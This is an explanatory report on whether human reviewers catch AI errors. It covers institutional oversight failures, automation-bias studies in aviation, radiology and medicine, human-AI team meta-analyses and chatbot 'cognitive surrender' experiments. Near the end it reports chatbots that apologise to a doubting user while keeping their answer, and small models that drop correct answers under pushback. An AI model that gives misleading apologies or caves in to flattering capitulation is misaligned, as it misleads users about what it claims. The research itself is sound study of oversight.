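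One weakness of public approval is that a majority may approve a system whose errors fall mostly on a minority, especially an unpopular one such as prisoners. Publishing error rates for each group would help people object, but a council could still ignore their objections. Green's ban on certain uses offers some protection, and courts could offer more. The EDPS describes a related proposal by Johann Laux, who wants institutions to build distrust into their procedures. Agencies would justify their systems, auditors would rotate to avoid growing too close to the people they audit, several people would share supervision of decisions, and those affected could challenge the results in court.

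### Reviewers who lacked power or time

Several systems have had formal human supervision that did little in practice. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART). It sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending, and officers used the result to help decide whether to charge someone or offer them a place on a rehabilitation programme called Checkpoint. The EDPS reports that the decision formally belonged to the officers but that they frequently followed the tool. It does not report how often they followed it when it was wrong, so the case is better evidence for the presumption of automation than for the claim that officers can't catch errors. Green's scheme would have required the force to find out whether officers could catch the tool's errors before introducing it.

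In Poland, the state employment service used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups that received different amounts of help. Advisers could change the result, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above. The advisers would therefore have failed the ICO's test of authority in some offices, and perhaps passed it in others with the same software and written rules. Only the institution could fix this. The same was true of the targets in Australia's Robodebt scheme. Staff there were supposed to check automatically generated claims that people had been overpaid welfare, but management rewarded them for the number of notices they issued, and many passed the notices on without proper review.

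A large study by the European Commission's research service suggests that employers also influence reviewers in less direct ways. According to the EDPS, the study included experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. They were no more likely to follow an AI designed to reduce bias than one that was not, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

Oversight by an institution can fail too, as it did with England's exam grades in 2020. The exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that adjusted grades according to each school's past results. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and disadvantaged students suffered disproportionately. Ofqual's External Advisory Group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm, but Ofqual asked for non-disclosure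 agreements and engaged with the society only to a limited extent.

Green could say that Ofqual had only advisers, whereas the proposed public review could have stopped the algorithm. That is fair, but it means an institutional check needs the same things as an individual one, including access to information and the power to refuse. Ofqual was a public body with a duty to set fair grades. Under a law that only required it to justify its own algorithm, it might have confidently defended the algorithm in a report and issued the same results.

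Some employers do not seem to realise that nobody is checking their recruitment software's decisions. The legal publisher Chambers reports that the ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many of those using automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions. A recruiter may interview every shortlisted candidate carefully and believe that she makes the decisions, although only those candidates receive meaningful human review and software has already rejected most of the applicants. The ICO did not say how many employers were in this position, and the 30 may not represent British employers in general. The law firm Freeths reports in *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance* that the regulator now expects employers to be more open with candidates, apply human review consistently and monitor their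 tools for bias.

Reviewers had the least time in the case of Lavender, the Israeli military's system for identifying suspected militants, if accounts that analysts approved each target after a few seconds are correct. The Israeli military has disputed such accounts and says that its analysts examine targets independently. Approval within seconds would satisfy a rule that a human must authorise each strike, but it would not protect the people the system identified.

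Both the legal duties and Green's remedy are hard to apply to such a case. The AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, and an army at war will not publish its targeting software for comment. A parliamentary committee or a military court could review the system in secret. This would be weaker than public approval, but the committee or court could still set a minimum time for analysts to spend on each target and require commanders to halt the system if analysts could not meet it.

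### What an institution cannot see

Defenders of human authority reply that an institution can only approve a system for a class of cases. Its tests may show that the system is right 99% of the time, but not which applicants it gets wrong. Whether it is wrong about a particular applicant often depends on something nobody thought to record. For example, when the 2020 algorithm graded a talented student at a school with poor results, her teacher knew of a reason to object that no average could show.

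Auditing a sample of decisions does not solve this problem. Suppose an agency decides 10,000 benefit claims a year, and 100 of them involve unusual circumstances that the system ignores. If the agency audits 10% of its decisions, the rate the EDPS checklist gives as an example, it will look at about ten of those 100 claims. Even then it may miss the problem, because the decision log may contain only what the system recorded. The EDPS warns that such audits usually come after the harm and leave people outside the sample without redress. Audits are much better at finding errors that affect many people in the same way.

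Green agrees that algorithms follow fixed rules and adapt badly to unusual circumstances, so the table leaves decisions that need much discretion mainly or wholly to people. If a parole board must weigh a man's risk against his illness and his conduct in prison, Green would keep the algorithm out of the decision unless research showed that using it helped.

But unusual cases also occur in decisions that seem to need no discretion. Whether an applicant for housing assistance has a disqualifying criminal record looks like a simple factual question, and an agency might reasonably leave it to a reliable background check. In Huq's example, Catherine Taylor lost her claim this way until one official looked into it. Green would allow some human supervision of such systems but warns that too much could make the decisions worse.

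An agency could reduce that risk by letting officials change a result only when they can identify a fact the system lacked or got wrong. Officials would need enough time to hear from the claimant, and the claimant would need to know what the system recorded about her. The agency could then check, as Green proposes, whether these overrides improve its decisions. It would have to rely on an official who has the file and can talk to the claimant to find the unusual fact.

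## Whether human reviewers catch the AI's mistakes

An official who has the file and can talk to the claimant may still fail to find the fact the system missed. She may also reject correct answers, and under the break-even rule described earlier, these wrong rejections can outweigh the errors she catches.

### Pilots and radiologists who received wrong advice

In the engine-fire experiment described earlier (*Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992), pilots were three times as likely to shut down the wrong engine with a faulty automated checklist as with a paper one. Aviation Today (2000) describes another simulation, in which pilots received a false engine-fire alert in the cockpit. The experimenters had reminded them that five other indicators would show a real fire, but virtually all the pilots shut down the engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the alert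 alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They knew the right rule but did not follow it, which suggests that making overseers aware of automation bias, as the EU's AI Act requires, may not achieve much.

Radiologists made similar errors in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong, so someone who accepted every suggestion would have made 12 errors. The last column of the table applies the radiologists' success rates to those 40 mammograms.

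| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Approximate errors in 40 mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 15.3 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 14.3 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 11.5 |

All three groups of radiologists did much worse when the suggestion was wrong, but they also gave the wrong category in nearly a fifth of the cases where it was right. The two less experienced groups would have made fewer errors by accepting every suggestion, even though 30% of the suggestions were wrong. The very experienced radiologists made slightly fewer errors than they would have by doing so.

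The experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it does not show how well the radiologists would have done unaided. Sánchez adds that the radiologists were responding to a simulated product, and warns against applying the figures directly to practice. A simulated study of 223 health professionals did measure unaided accuracy, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that wrong AI recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below that baseline.

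Experience also helped in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked for weak spots in the brain's arteries. When the AI raised false alarms, the share of scans rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. However, Jovchevski and colleagues cite a later study by Mosier's group in which experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones. Perhaps experience of a task gives people grounds to disagree with a machine, but they stop checking it after it has been reliable for a long time.

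AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study, published in July 2026, in which Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham tested a commercial AI system. Ten readers interpreted 60 cases without the AI and then, six weeks later, with it. The cases included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and left unmarked. The readers typically found 71% of these cancers on their own, but only 39% with the AI.

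Eye-tracking showed that the readers fixated on points in these images less often and more briefly, but the differences were small. The average fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. These differences alone seem unlikely to explain such a large drop. The readers may have looked at the cancer but judged it harmless because it was unmarked.

False alarms had the opposite effect from that in the aneurysm study. Among healthy women whose scans the AI wrongly marked, readers correctly dismissed 39% of cases when they used the AI and 21% when they did not. The system marked any region that scored at least 10 out of 100, so a low score beside a mark may have reassured readers who would otherwise have recalled the woman for tests.

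An AI system can cause errors like these and still improve a radiologist's overall results. Suppose that software marks 85 of 100 cancers, and that a radiologist working alone would find 72, including 11 of the 15 the software misses. With the software, she might find 80 of the marked cancers and 6 of the unmarked ones. Her total rises to 86, although she misses five cancers she would have found alone. This may be why other studies of the same kind of software are more encouraging. The ten residents in the study by Cîrlig and colleagues identified 82.3% of suspicious breasts with AI and 72.0% without it. An expert consensus, not biopsy, determined which breasts were suspicious. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane describes another July 2026 study, in which AI brought the cancer detection rate of general radiologists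 closer to that of breast specialists.

### When people and AI together do better than either alone

A hospital deciding whether to keep a human reviewer needs to compare how the reviewer and the AI perform as a team with how each performs alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 370 results from 106 experiments that measured all three. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. A g of 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

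People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23). When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In one set of experiments, people alone classified 81% of bird photographs correctly and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the AI 73%, and together they reached 69%. If this explanation is right, human review adds most where the AI is weakest, and it would become less useful as AI improves unless reviewers have information that the AI lacks.

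Pairing an AI with a more accurate human doesn't guarantee better decisions than the human would make alone. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared different first readers in a system where a second reader makes the final decision. The AI alone was right in 74.0% of cases, and radiologists reading first were right in 84.5% on average. When a radiologist read second after the AI, the final decision was right in 80.8% of cases, compared with 85.0% when both readers were radiologists. The radiologist corrected many of the AI's errors, but the pair still did worse than an average radiologist alone.

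The 2024 analysis covered experiments published up to June 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse studies of generative AI, and will keep adding new ones. In October 2026, *AutoAnalysis* covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The first figure by itself would make AI assistance look like a clear success, and most studies allow only that comparison, because just 171 of the 1,955 results came with a measurement of the AI working alone.

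Both analyses mix professionals with students and paid online participants, and combine outcomes as different as speed, accuracy and creative quality. The baseline is also hard to beat, because it is the better performer chosen after the results are in, whereas a hospital must choose in advance. The averages therefore don't justify removing the reviewers at a particular hospital, but they do mean that anyone who assumes a person plus an AI must be better than the AI alone needs evidence for it. The newer analysis also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of the work, but this finding was exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too.

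### Doctors who leave good advice unused

Studies of automation bias usually plant wrong advice and count how many people follow it. They give much less attention to cases where people reject good advice, which can harm patients just as badly. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, some with access to a language model. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with access and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Access helped very little even though the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided physicians.

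The gap between AI and unaided doctors on written cases has remained large. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared their plans for primary care patients on a scale from 0 to 100. Physicians scored 66.9 for choosing tests, and Anthropic's Claude Opus scored 90.3. Reviewers rated 20.7% of the physicians' plans and 4.7% of Opus's as poor or very poor. The comparison did not include physicians working with the AI.

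The 2026 version of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of that kind. It used 100 cases based on real questions that general physicians had sent to specialists. Each of 101 American physicians wrote management plans for six cases: two with conventional resources only, two with a chat window connected to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Specialists had already rated thousands of possible actions for these cases, so a plan lost points for including harmful steps or leaving out important ones.

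The physicians did better with AI than without it, but they still scored below leading models working alone on the same cases. Wu and colleagues found from the chat records that the physicians had often left the AI's good recommendations out of their plans. Some did not use the AI at all, and those who did averaged only 1.8 exchanges with it per case.

If the physicians had added everything GPT-5.4 suggested in the chats to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' plans or GPT-5.4's suggestions alone. The physicians had therefore thought of useful steps that GPT-5.4 had not mentioned in those chats. Defenders of deference can cite the fact that the physicians would also have scored higher by submitting a leading model's plan, but the best policy would have been to add the AI's suggestions to their own.

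The scoring probably exaggerates the loss somewhat. Many of the missing items concerned counselling and follow-up, and a physician may leave "tell the patient to return if symptoms worsen" out of a written plan because she would say it anyway. Merging two lists also tends to raise a score when most errors are omissions. Still, some physicians ignored the AI altogether, and that is not a result of the scoring rules.

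In the wider test of 20 language models and four specialised medical tools, following the advice directly could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which are hard for a reviewer to catch. A plan that lacks an urgent blood test can look as sensible as a complete one, so the physician has to think of the test herself.

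Another AI may sometimes catch an AI's mistakes. Wu and colleagues had language models review each other's plans and found that this could reduce harmful errors, particularly when the models came from different companies and a strong model made the final review. A weak final reviewer could make the plans worse. An AI reviewer is therefore an alternative to a hurried human one, but either is a useful check only if it corrects more errors than it adds.

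Doctors may rely on AI less in ordinary clinics than in experiments with planted errors. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that assisted consultations with specialists. If doctors had been copying the chatbot's assessments, their notes should have looked different from those of doctors without it, but a statistical classifier could hardly distinguish the two sets. The paper calls this compelling evidence against direct copying. However, the finding does not show that doctors caught the chatbot's mistakes, because doctors who ignored its assessments would have produced the same result.

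### Hiring and lending with a discriminatory AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the hiring and lending experiment that the EDPS cites. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They first had 528 people in Italy and Germany act as applicants, who added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance, and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers then trained software to predict these results from details such as education, income and an interview score. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and it favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. A "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

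Next, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking chose between applicants in 12 pairs. One group decided unaided, another saw the fair software's grades, and a third saw the generic software's grades. The researchers told the two groups with software which kind they had, and warned those with the generic version that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. They paid all participants according to how well a chosen applicant had performed or how much that applicant had repaid.

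The warning made little difference. The professionals failed to guard against the generic software's discrimination and were as likely to follow it as the fair software. Participants who decided unaided slightly favoured women. With the generic software, participants' choices disadvantaged women and Italians. The fair software removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

The overseers also followed the software very little. Even when it graded one applicant clearly above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by following either version throughout, but as a group they earned no more than people without software. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The EU Policy Lab (2024), which is part of the Commission, says the overseers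 "largely ignored AI advice".

These findings are consistent with each other if the software's grades slightly influenced everyone, whether or not the grades were sound. The professionals could reject most of the advice and still absorb some of its bias, because they were not specifically rejecting the biased advice. Some of their resistance was understandable, since participants said afterwards that they doubted software could grade an interview and complained that they never found out whether their choices or the software's had been right. Only a few euros were at stake, so the experiment is better evidence of how professionals respond to such grades than of how often they would override them at work. Kaya and Bogers (2026) note that studies comparing the fairness of human, AI and combined hiring decisions remain scarce.

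### Catching false alarms and overruling real cancers

Breast screening gives better evidence about review, because doctors eventually learn which women had cancer. In Britain's National Health Service, two people normally read each mammogram, and a further review called arbitration settles disagreements. At some centres, arbitrators also review every case that both readers want to recall. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google AI system in place of the second reader, using past scans from 45,602 women. Pairs drawn from 22 readers then arbitrated the cases as they would in their clinics. The researchers had records for 39 months after each scan, so they knew about cancers that nobody had found at the time.

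Before arbitration, the first reader or the AI had flagged 65.4% of the women who had cancer or were later diagnosed with it, and 11.8% of the women without cancer. After arbitration, these shares fell to 49.2% and 3.2%. The arbitrators cancelled roughly 3,900 unnecessary recalls in this group and about 117 recalls of women with cancer.

The arbitrators cancelled the recalls of 93 women with cancer whom the AI had flagged. In real life, 13 of these cancers had been found at screening, 28 through symptoms before the next screening, and 52 at the next screening round. Not all of these cancellations were under-reliance on a correct AI mark. Experts could locate the cancer in 84 of the 93 cases, and in 36 of those the AI had marked the wrong place. An arbitrator who looked at such a mark and saw healthy tissue had judged the mark correctly, even though the woman had cancer.

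With arbitration, the first reader and the AI performed about as well as two human readers, who ended up at 48.0% and 3.5%. They also needed about 40% less reading time, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading. Human review filtered out false alarms, but it also removed most of the AI's advantage in finding cancers early. Before arbitration, the first reader and the AI together had flagged about a third of the cancers that appeared between screenings or at the next one. After arbitration, only about 8% were still flagged. The value of this tradeoff depends on how one weighs about 33 unnecessary recalls against one cancer that doctors might have treated sooner.

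The arbitrators knew that their decisions would not affect any patient, whereas the Swedish MASAI trial tested AI support in actual screening. The medical reference service epocrates reports that AI-supported reading identified a larger share of cancers than the 73.8% identified by standard double reading, and that both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. This is strong evidence that the AI-supported arrangement was better than the old one. But no group had its scans read by AI alone, so the trial cannot show how much the radiologists improved or worsened the AI's performance.

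### Studies that could settle the matter

A decisive study would take place in ordinary work. For every case, researchers would record the reviewer's own judgement, the AI's output and the final decision, then establish the correct answer without relying on that decision. They could count how many of the AI's errors the reviewers corrected and how many of its correct answers they changed to wrong ones, and weight each kind of mistake by the harm it does. They could also record what the AI would have decided alone and compare that with what later happened, without leaving any patient's care to it. To measure the AI's influence on reviewers, they could randomly vary whether reviewers see its output before or after committing to a judgement.

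A study of how often reviewers catch an AI's mistakes in real work must be large if the AI makes few of them. With an error rate of 1%, 1,000 cases would contain only about ten errors. Researchers would need about 100 errors, and therefore about 10,000 cases, to estimate the share that reviewers catch to within ten percentage points. Laboratory studies can be smaller because they include errors more often. Chen's team, for example, used 60 cases, 28 of which had wrong AI suggestions. But reviewers who see an error every few minutes may stay more alert than those who see one a week. Planting a few test errors in real work, as the EDPS suggests, would keep errors rare while providing enough over a year to estimate the share caught.

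Pesapane wants radiologists to write a short note whenever they overrule the AI or it overrules them, so that each department learns where its software fails. These notes would take little effort and be useful, but they would leave out every case in which the radiologist and the AI made the same mistake. To find those, departments would also have to follow up a sample of cases in which the two agreed.

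Courts and parole boards face a harder problem, because nobody can observe what someone kept in prison would have done if released. Researchers could compare boards that receive similar cases but release different shares of them, and check how the additional prisoners released by the more lenient boards behave. That would show whether overriding a "high risk" rating tends to be a mistake for borderline prisoners, but it would reveal little about those whom every board keeps in prison.

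## Why confident answers displace people's own judgement

The radiologists and doctors in the studies of human review were using AI in their own field. Psychologists have also studied members of the public who solve puzzles or answer quiz questions with access to an ordinary chatbot. These experiments examine whether people who can get a ready answer still work out their own, a step that comes before accepting or rejecting advice.

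### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Shaw and Nave used seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each has a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly and a right one that takes some thought. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. If it cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together would cost $1.20.

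In the first of three experiments, 121 people solved the puzzles alone in a university laboratory. Another 238 had a chatbot beside each puzzle, which they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, always with a short justification. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was correct, a gain of 25 percentage points, and 31.5% right when it was wrong, a loss of about 14 points, which the paper rounds to 15.

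News coverage has reported that people accepted wrong answers 73% or 80% of the time. Both figures come from the paper, and both exclude the puzzles on which people never opened the chat. The higher figure is from the first experiment, where people who opened the chat and got a wrong answer adopted it 79.8% of the time, as Shaw explains in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Participants in that experiment opened the chat on only 53% of the puzzles where it was wrong, so they adopted a wrong answer on about 42% of all such puzzles. The lower figure pools all three experiments, which had 1,372 participants. When they opened the chat and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 73.2% of the time, rejected it and found the right answer 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time.

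Even these figures overstate the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given its wrong answer anyway. If the chatbot had no effect when people didn't open it, the whole 14-point loss came from the 53% of puzzles on which they did. Accuracy on those puzzles must have fallen by about 27 points. So of every 80 wrong answers that people took from the chatbot, roughly 27 replaced a right answer, and in the other 53 cases people would probably have been wrong without it.

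The chatbot also made people more confident. Those who had it rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 65.3 for those working alone. People who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence in each answer separately and were about as sure when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right, though the answers they felt surest of were still somewhat more likely to be correct.

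### What time limits and payment changed

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. In the third, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it. Everyone in these two experiments could use the chatbot on all but one randomly chosen puzzle, and their results on that puzzle show how well they did alone. The other columns of the table cover people who opened the chat at least twice.

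| | Correct without the chatbot | Correct when the chatbot was right | Correct when the chatbot was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| 30 seconds per puzzle | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| No payment or feedback | 42.4% | 77.2% | 26.8% |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 84.8% | 40.6% |

People who had a time limit and a chatbot that gave correct answers did much better than people with unlimited time and no chatbot. The time limit did not clearly make people more willing to follow wrong answers, but it made it harder for them to replace those answers with correct ones. People who rejected a wrong answer under the time limit failed to give the right one more than twice as often as they succeeded, partly because the researchers counted running out of time as a failure.

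Payment and feedback made people more selective. People who received both rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% among those who received neither, and accepted slightly more of its right ones. They could evidently check more than the other group had, but they still followed most of the wrong answers. Because payment and feedback came together, the experiment cannot show which of them helped.

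Participants who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. Those who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who enjoyed thinking hard, were generally less likely to do so. These are correlations, and people may trust AI because it has usually been right when they used it.

### How a ready answer can cut thinking short

Many psychologists distinguish fast, intuitive thinking from slow deliberation. Someone who first thinks that the ball costs 10 cents may have a slight feeling that this is wrong, which prompts her to do the sum. Shaw and Nave think that a chatbot's fluent answer weakens this feeling. If she reads "10 cents" with a neat explanation, her first thought seems confirmed, and she moves on. If she asks the chatbot before thinking, she has no first thought to doubt. Wharton Executive Education (2026) similarly says that the sense that "something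 doesn't add up" appears to be suppressed when people use AI.

This explanation fits the rise in confidence and the effect of payment, but Shaw and Nave inferred it from people's answers without measuring their doubts directly. They counted every wrong answer that someone adopted as cognitive surrender, even though a person could think hard about the chatbot's justification, miss the flaw and adopt the answer. So the 73% measures how often people ended up with the chatbot's wrong answer, and is only indirect evidence of how little they thought about it.

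### Giving up "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave did not measure whether participants in their experiments would have preferred not to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied the choice of whether to answer in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, which reports five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let participants decline to answer any of them.

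The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would be likely to make something up. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost every question wrong. The researchers wanted wrong advice because if an accurate chatbot had told people the colour of the uniform, fewer "I don't know" replies would have shown only that people had learned the answer.

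In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could ask the chatbot declined 6%. The live chatbot failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with prerecorded answers. This time, people without AI declined 44% of the questions, and people with it declined 3%.

In another experiment, people rated their confidence after each question. When they weren't paid for accuracy, average confidence rose from 29.6 out of 100 without AI to 75.9 with it, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. Low ratings on declined questions may have pulled down the average for the group without AI, but this explains little of the gap. That group declined only 17% of the questions, so even if all of those ratings had been zero, its average on the questions it answered would have been about 36. The chatbot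 also did more than fill gaps in people's knowledge. Since accuracy fell, some people must have given up answers that they knew or would have guessed correctly.

Marcoccia and colleagues then tested whether people would be more careful if mistakes cost them money. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer, so they should have answered only if they thought they were more than 50% likely to be right. In the version where people were reminded of the rules before every question, those with AI asked for its advice on 4.5 questions out of six, compared with 5.3 without payment. Their share of correct answers rose from 11% to 16%, and they declined 8% of the questions instead of 2%.

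That was still far below the 41% declined by paid participants without AI. By these averages, someone with the chatbot would lose about 36 cents over six questions, while someone without it would lose about 3 cents. The researchers had predicted that AI would weaken payment's effect on people's willingness to decline, but they found no clear sign of this. Payment made people slightly more cautious with or without AI.

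In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically beside each question, as AI summaries do above search results. Without payment, people who saw the advice declined 1% of the questions, compared with 35% among those who saw none, so the effect doesn't depend on a person deciding to ask for advice.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest three possible explanations. People may trust the AI, they may feel that it is easier to commit to an answer when one is already available, or the fluent wording may remove the feeling of uncertainty that would have made them pause. The experiments do not show which is right. The result is surprising because earlier research found that people usually give others' advice too little weight, moving only about a third of the way towards it.

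Film trivia is a poor guide to more serious decisions. People can't work out the colour of a uniform they don't remember, so they have little to check the chatbot's answer against, whereas a radiologist has the scan. A radiologist also benefits from suspending judgement because she can order an ultrasound to find out more, while answering "I don't know" in a quiz yields no new information. The advice was also almost always wrong by design, though some stronger chatbots often answered all but the hardest question correctly. Marcoccia and colleagues expect the same effect wherever an AI readily supplies a confident answer, but they acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right.

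### Displayed reasoning and a confident tone

Many chatbots show some of their reasoning, or a summary of it, before they answer. Lack and colleagues point out that phrases about assuming something and then reconsidering the evidence sound like a person thinking carefully. They argue that this resemblance makes it natural to treat the chatbot as something that could judge on one's behalf, but doesn't by itself make people defer. For example, nobody asks a child to calculate a dose of medicine, even though a child can think. People defer when they also believe the chatbot is more competent than they are.

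Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested how showing an AI's reasoning affects people who know something important that the AI does not. Their 752 participants played hiring managers and judged candidates by ratings for education and experience. From halfway through, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which mattered more than either of the others. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this rating. Participants decided on each candidate before seeing the AI's recommendation, and could then change their decision.

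In this second half, people who saw only the recommendation agreed with it in 77.3% of final decisions, compared with 81.3% for those who also saw a short version of the reasoning and 81.7% for those who saw a long version. But the new rating improved accuracy by only 15.0 percentage points for people who saw the long version, compared with 18.2 for those who saw no reasoning.

However, all groups agreed with the AI less often once they had information it lacked. The displayed reasoning had an effect of only about four points, and the task was artificial. But the experiment rules out two explanations, that people did not know what the AI was missing and that they had not formed their own view.

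Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high school graduates answers to science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them to solve. Half of the answers were wrong. The paper concludes that displayed reasoning persuades people to accept answers whether or not they are correct, but its figures support this only weakly. People who saw the model's full reasoning accepted 76% of the correct answers, compared with 61% among people who saw the answer alone. The reported accuracy implies that they also accepted about 55% of the wrong answers, compared with 53%. The reasoning therefore seems to have helped people recognise correct answers while barely increasing their acceptance of wrong ones. An explanation written afterwards to defend the answer looks worse, since it raised acceptance of wrong answers to about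 58%. However, with only 25 people in each group, differences of a few points could easily be chance.

Confident wording can make people less likely to report an AI's mistakes, even when the reasoning stays the same. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people an AI's moral judgement of a pictured situation, with an explanation. The researchers had put a mistake into most of the explanations. Some versions used confident phrases such as "definitely" and "without doubt", while others used neutral or more tentative language. With neutral wording, 47.0% of people reported a mistake, compared with 40.5% with confident wording. Their agreement with the judgement and their stated trust in the system hardly changed.

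This fits the idea that a confident tone makes people look less closely without persuading them that the conclusion is right. Part of the drop may be harmless, because the percentages appear to include explanations that had no mistake, so some people may only have raised fewer false alarms. But the drop was largest when the explanation left out an important step. These omissions were hard to notice anyway, and people missed about 60% of them. Omissions were also the most common mistake in the unaltered explanations from six AI models that Park and colleagues examined.

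### How chatbots answer a user who disagrees

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) tested how chatbots respond when a user doubts their answers. The researchers sent scripted objections to 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 (both since replaced by newer models), and collected 32,340 replies. The objections ranged from mild doubts to "That's completely false" and gave no new evidence.

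In 85% of the replies, the model validated the user, for example by apologising or saying that the user had raised a good point. But in 65% it kept its original claim. About a third of the replies contained an explicit apology, and 59% of these apologies accompanied an unchanged claim. A user might read the apology, assume that the model has corrected itself, and act on the same answer as before.

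Keeping the claim was often right, since Alnasser and colleagues estimate that about 96% of the models' original answers to factual questions were correct. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of replies, while a small DeepSeek model did so in 40%. Models referred the user to an outside authority, often a doctor, in 57% of replies to challenges about medical advice, but in only 6% of replies about facts. No real users took part, so the study does not show how often people misread such replies.

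Some models abandon correct answers too easily. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) tested two models much smaller than those behind the leading chatbots. When a user objected, the models replaced a correct answer with a wrong one about 42% of the time, but corrected a wrong answer only about 13% of the time. At these rates, objecting lowers a model's accuracy if more than about 24% of its original answers were right. A user who objects without giving a reason therefore learns little from the reply, because the model may be repeating a wrong answer or abandoning a right one.

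### Reasonable trust or surrender

People who followed the chatbots in these experiments may have acted sensibly. They weren't told that the researchers had arranged for the advice to be wrong. Suppose someone solves fewer than half of such puzzles herself and believes, from using chatbots in daily life, that chatbots solve nine in ten. The track-record argument for deference implies that she should take the chatbot's answer.

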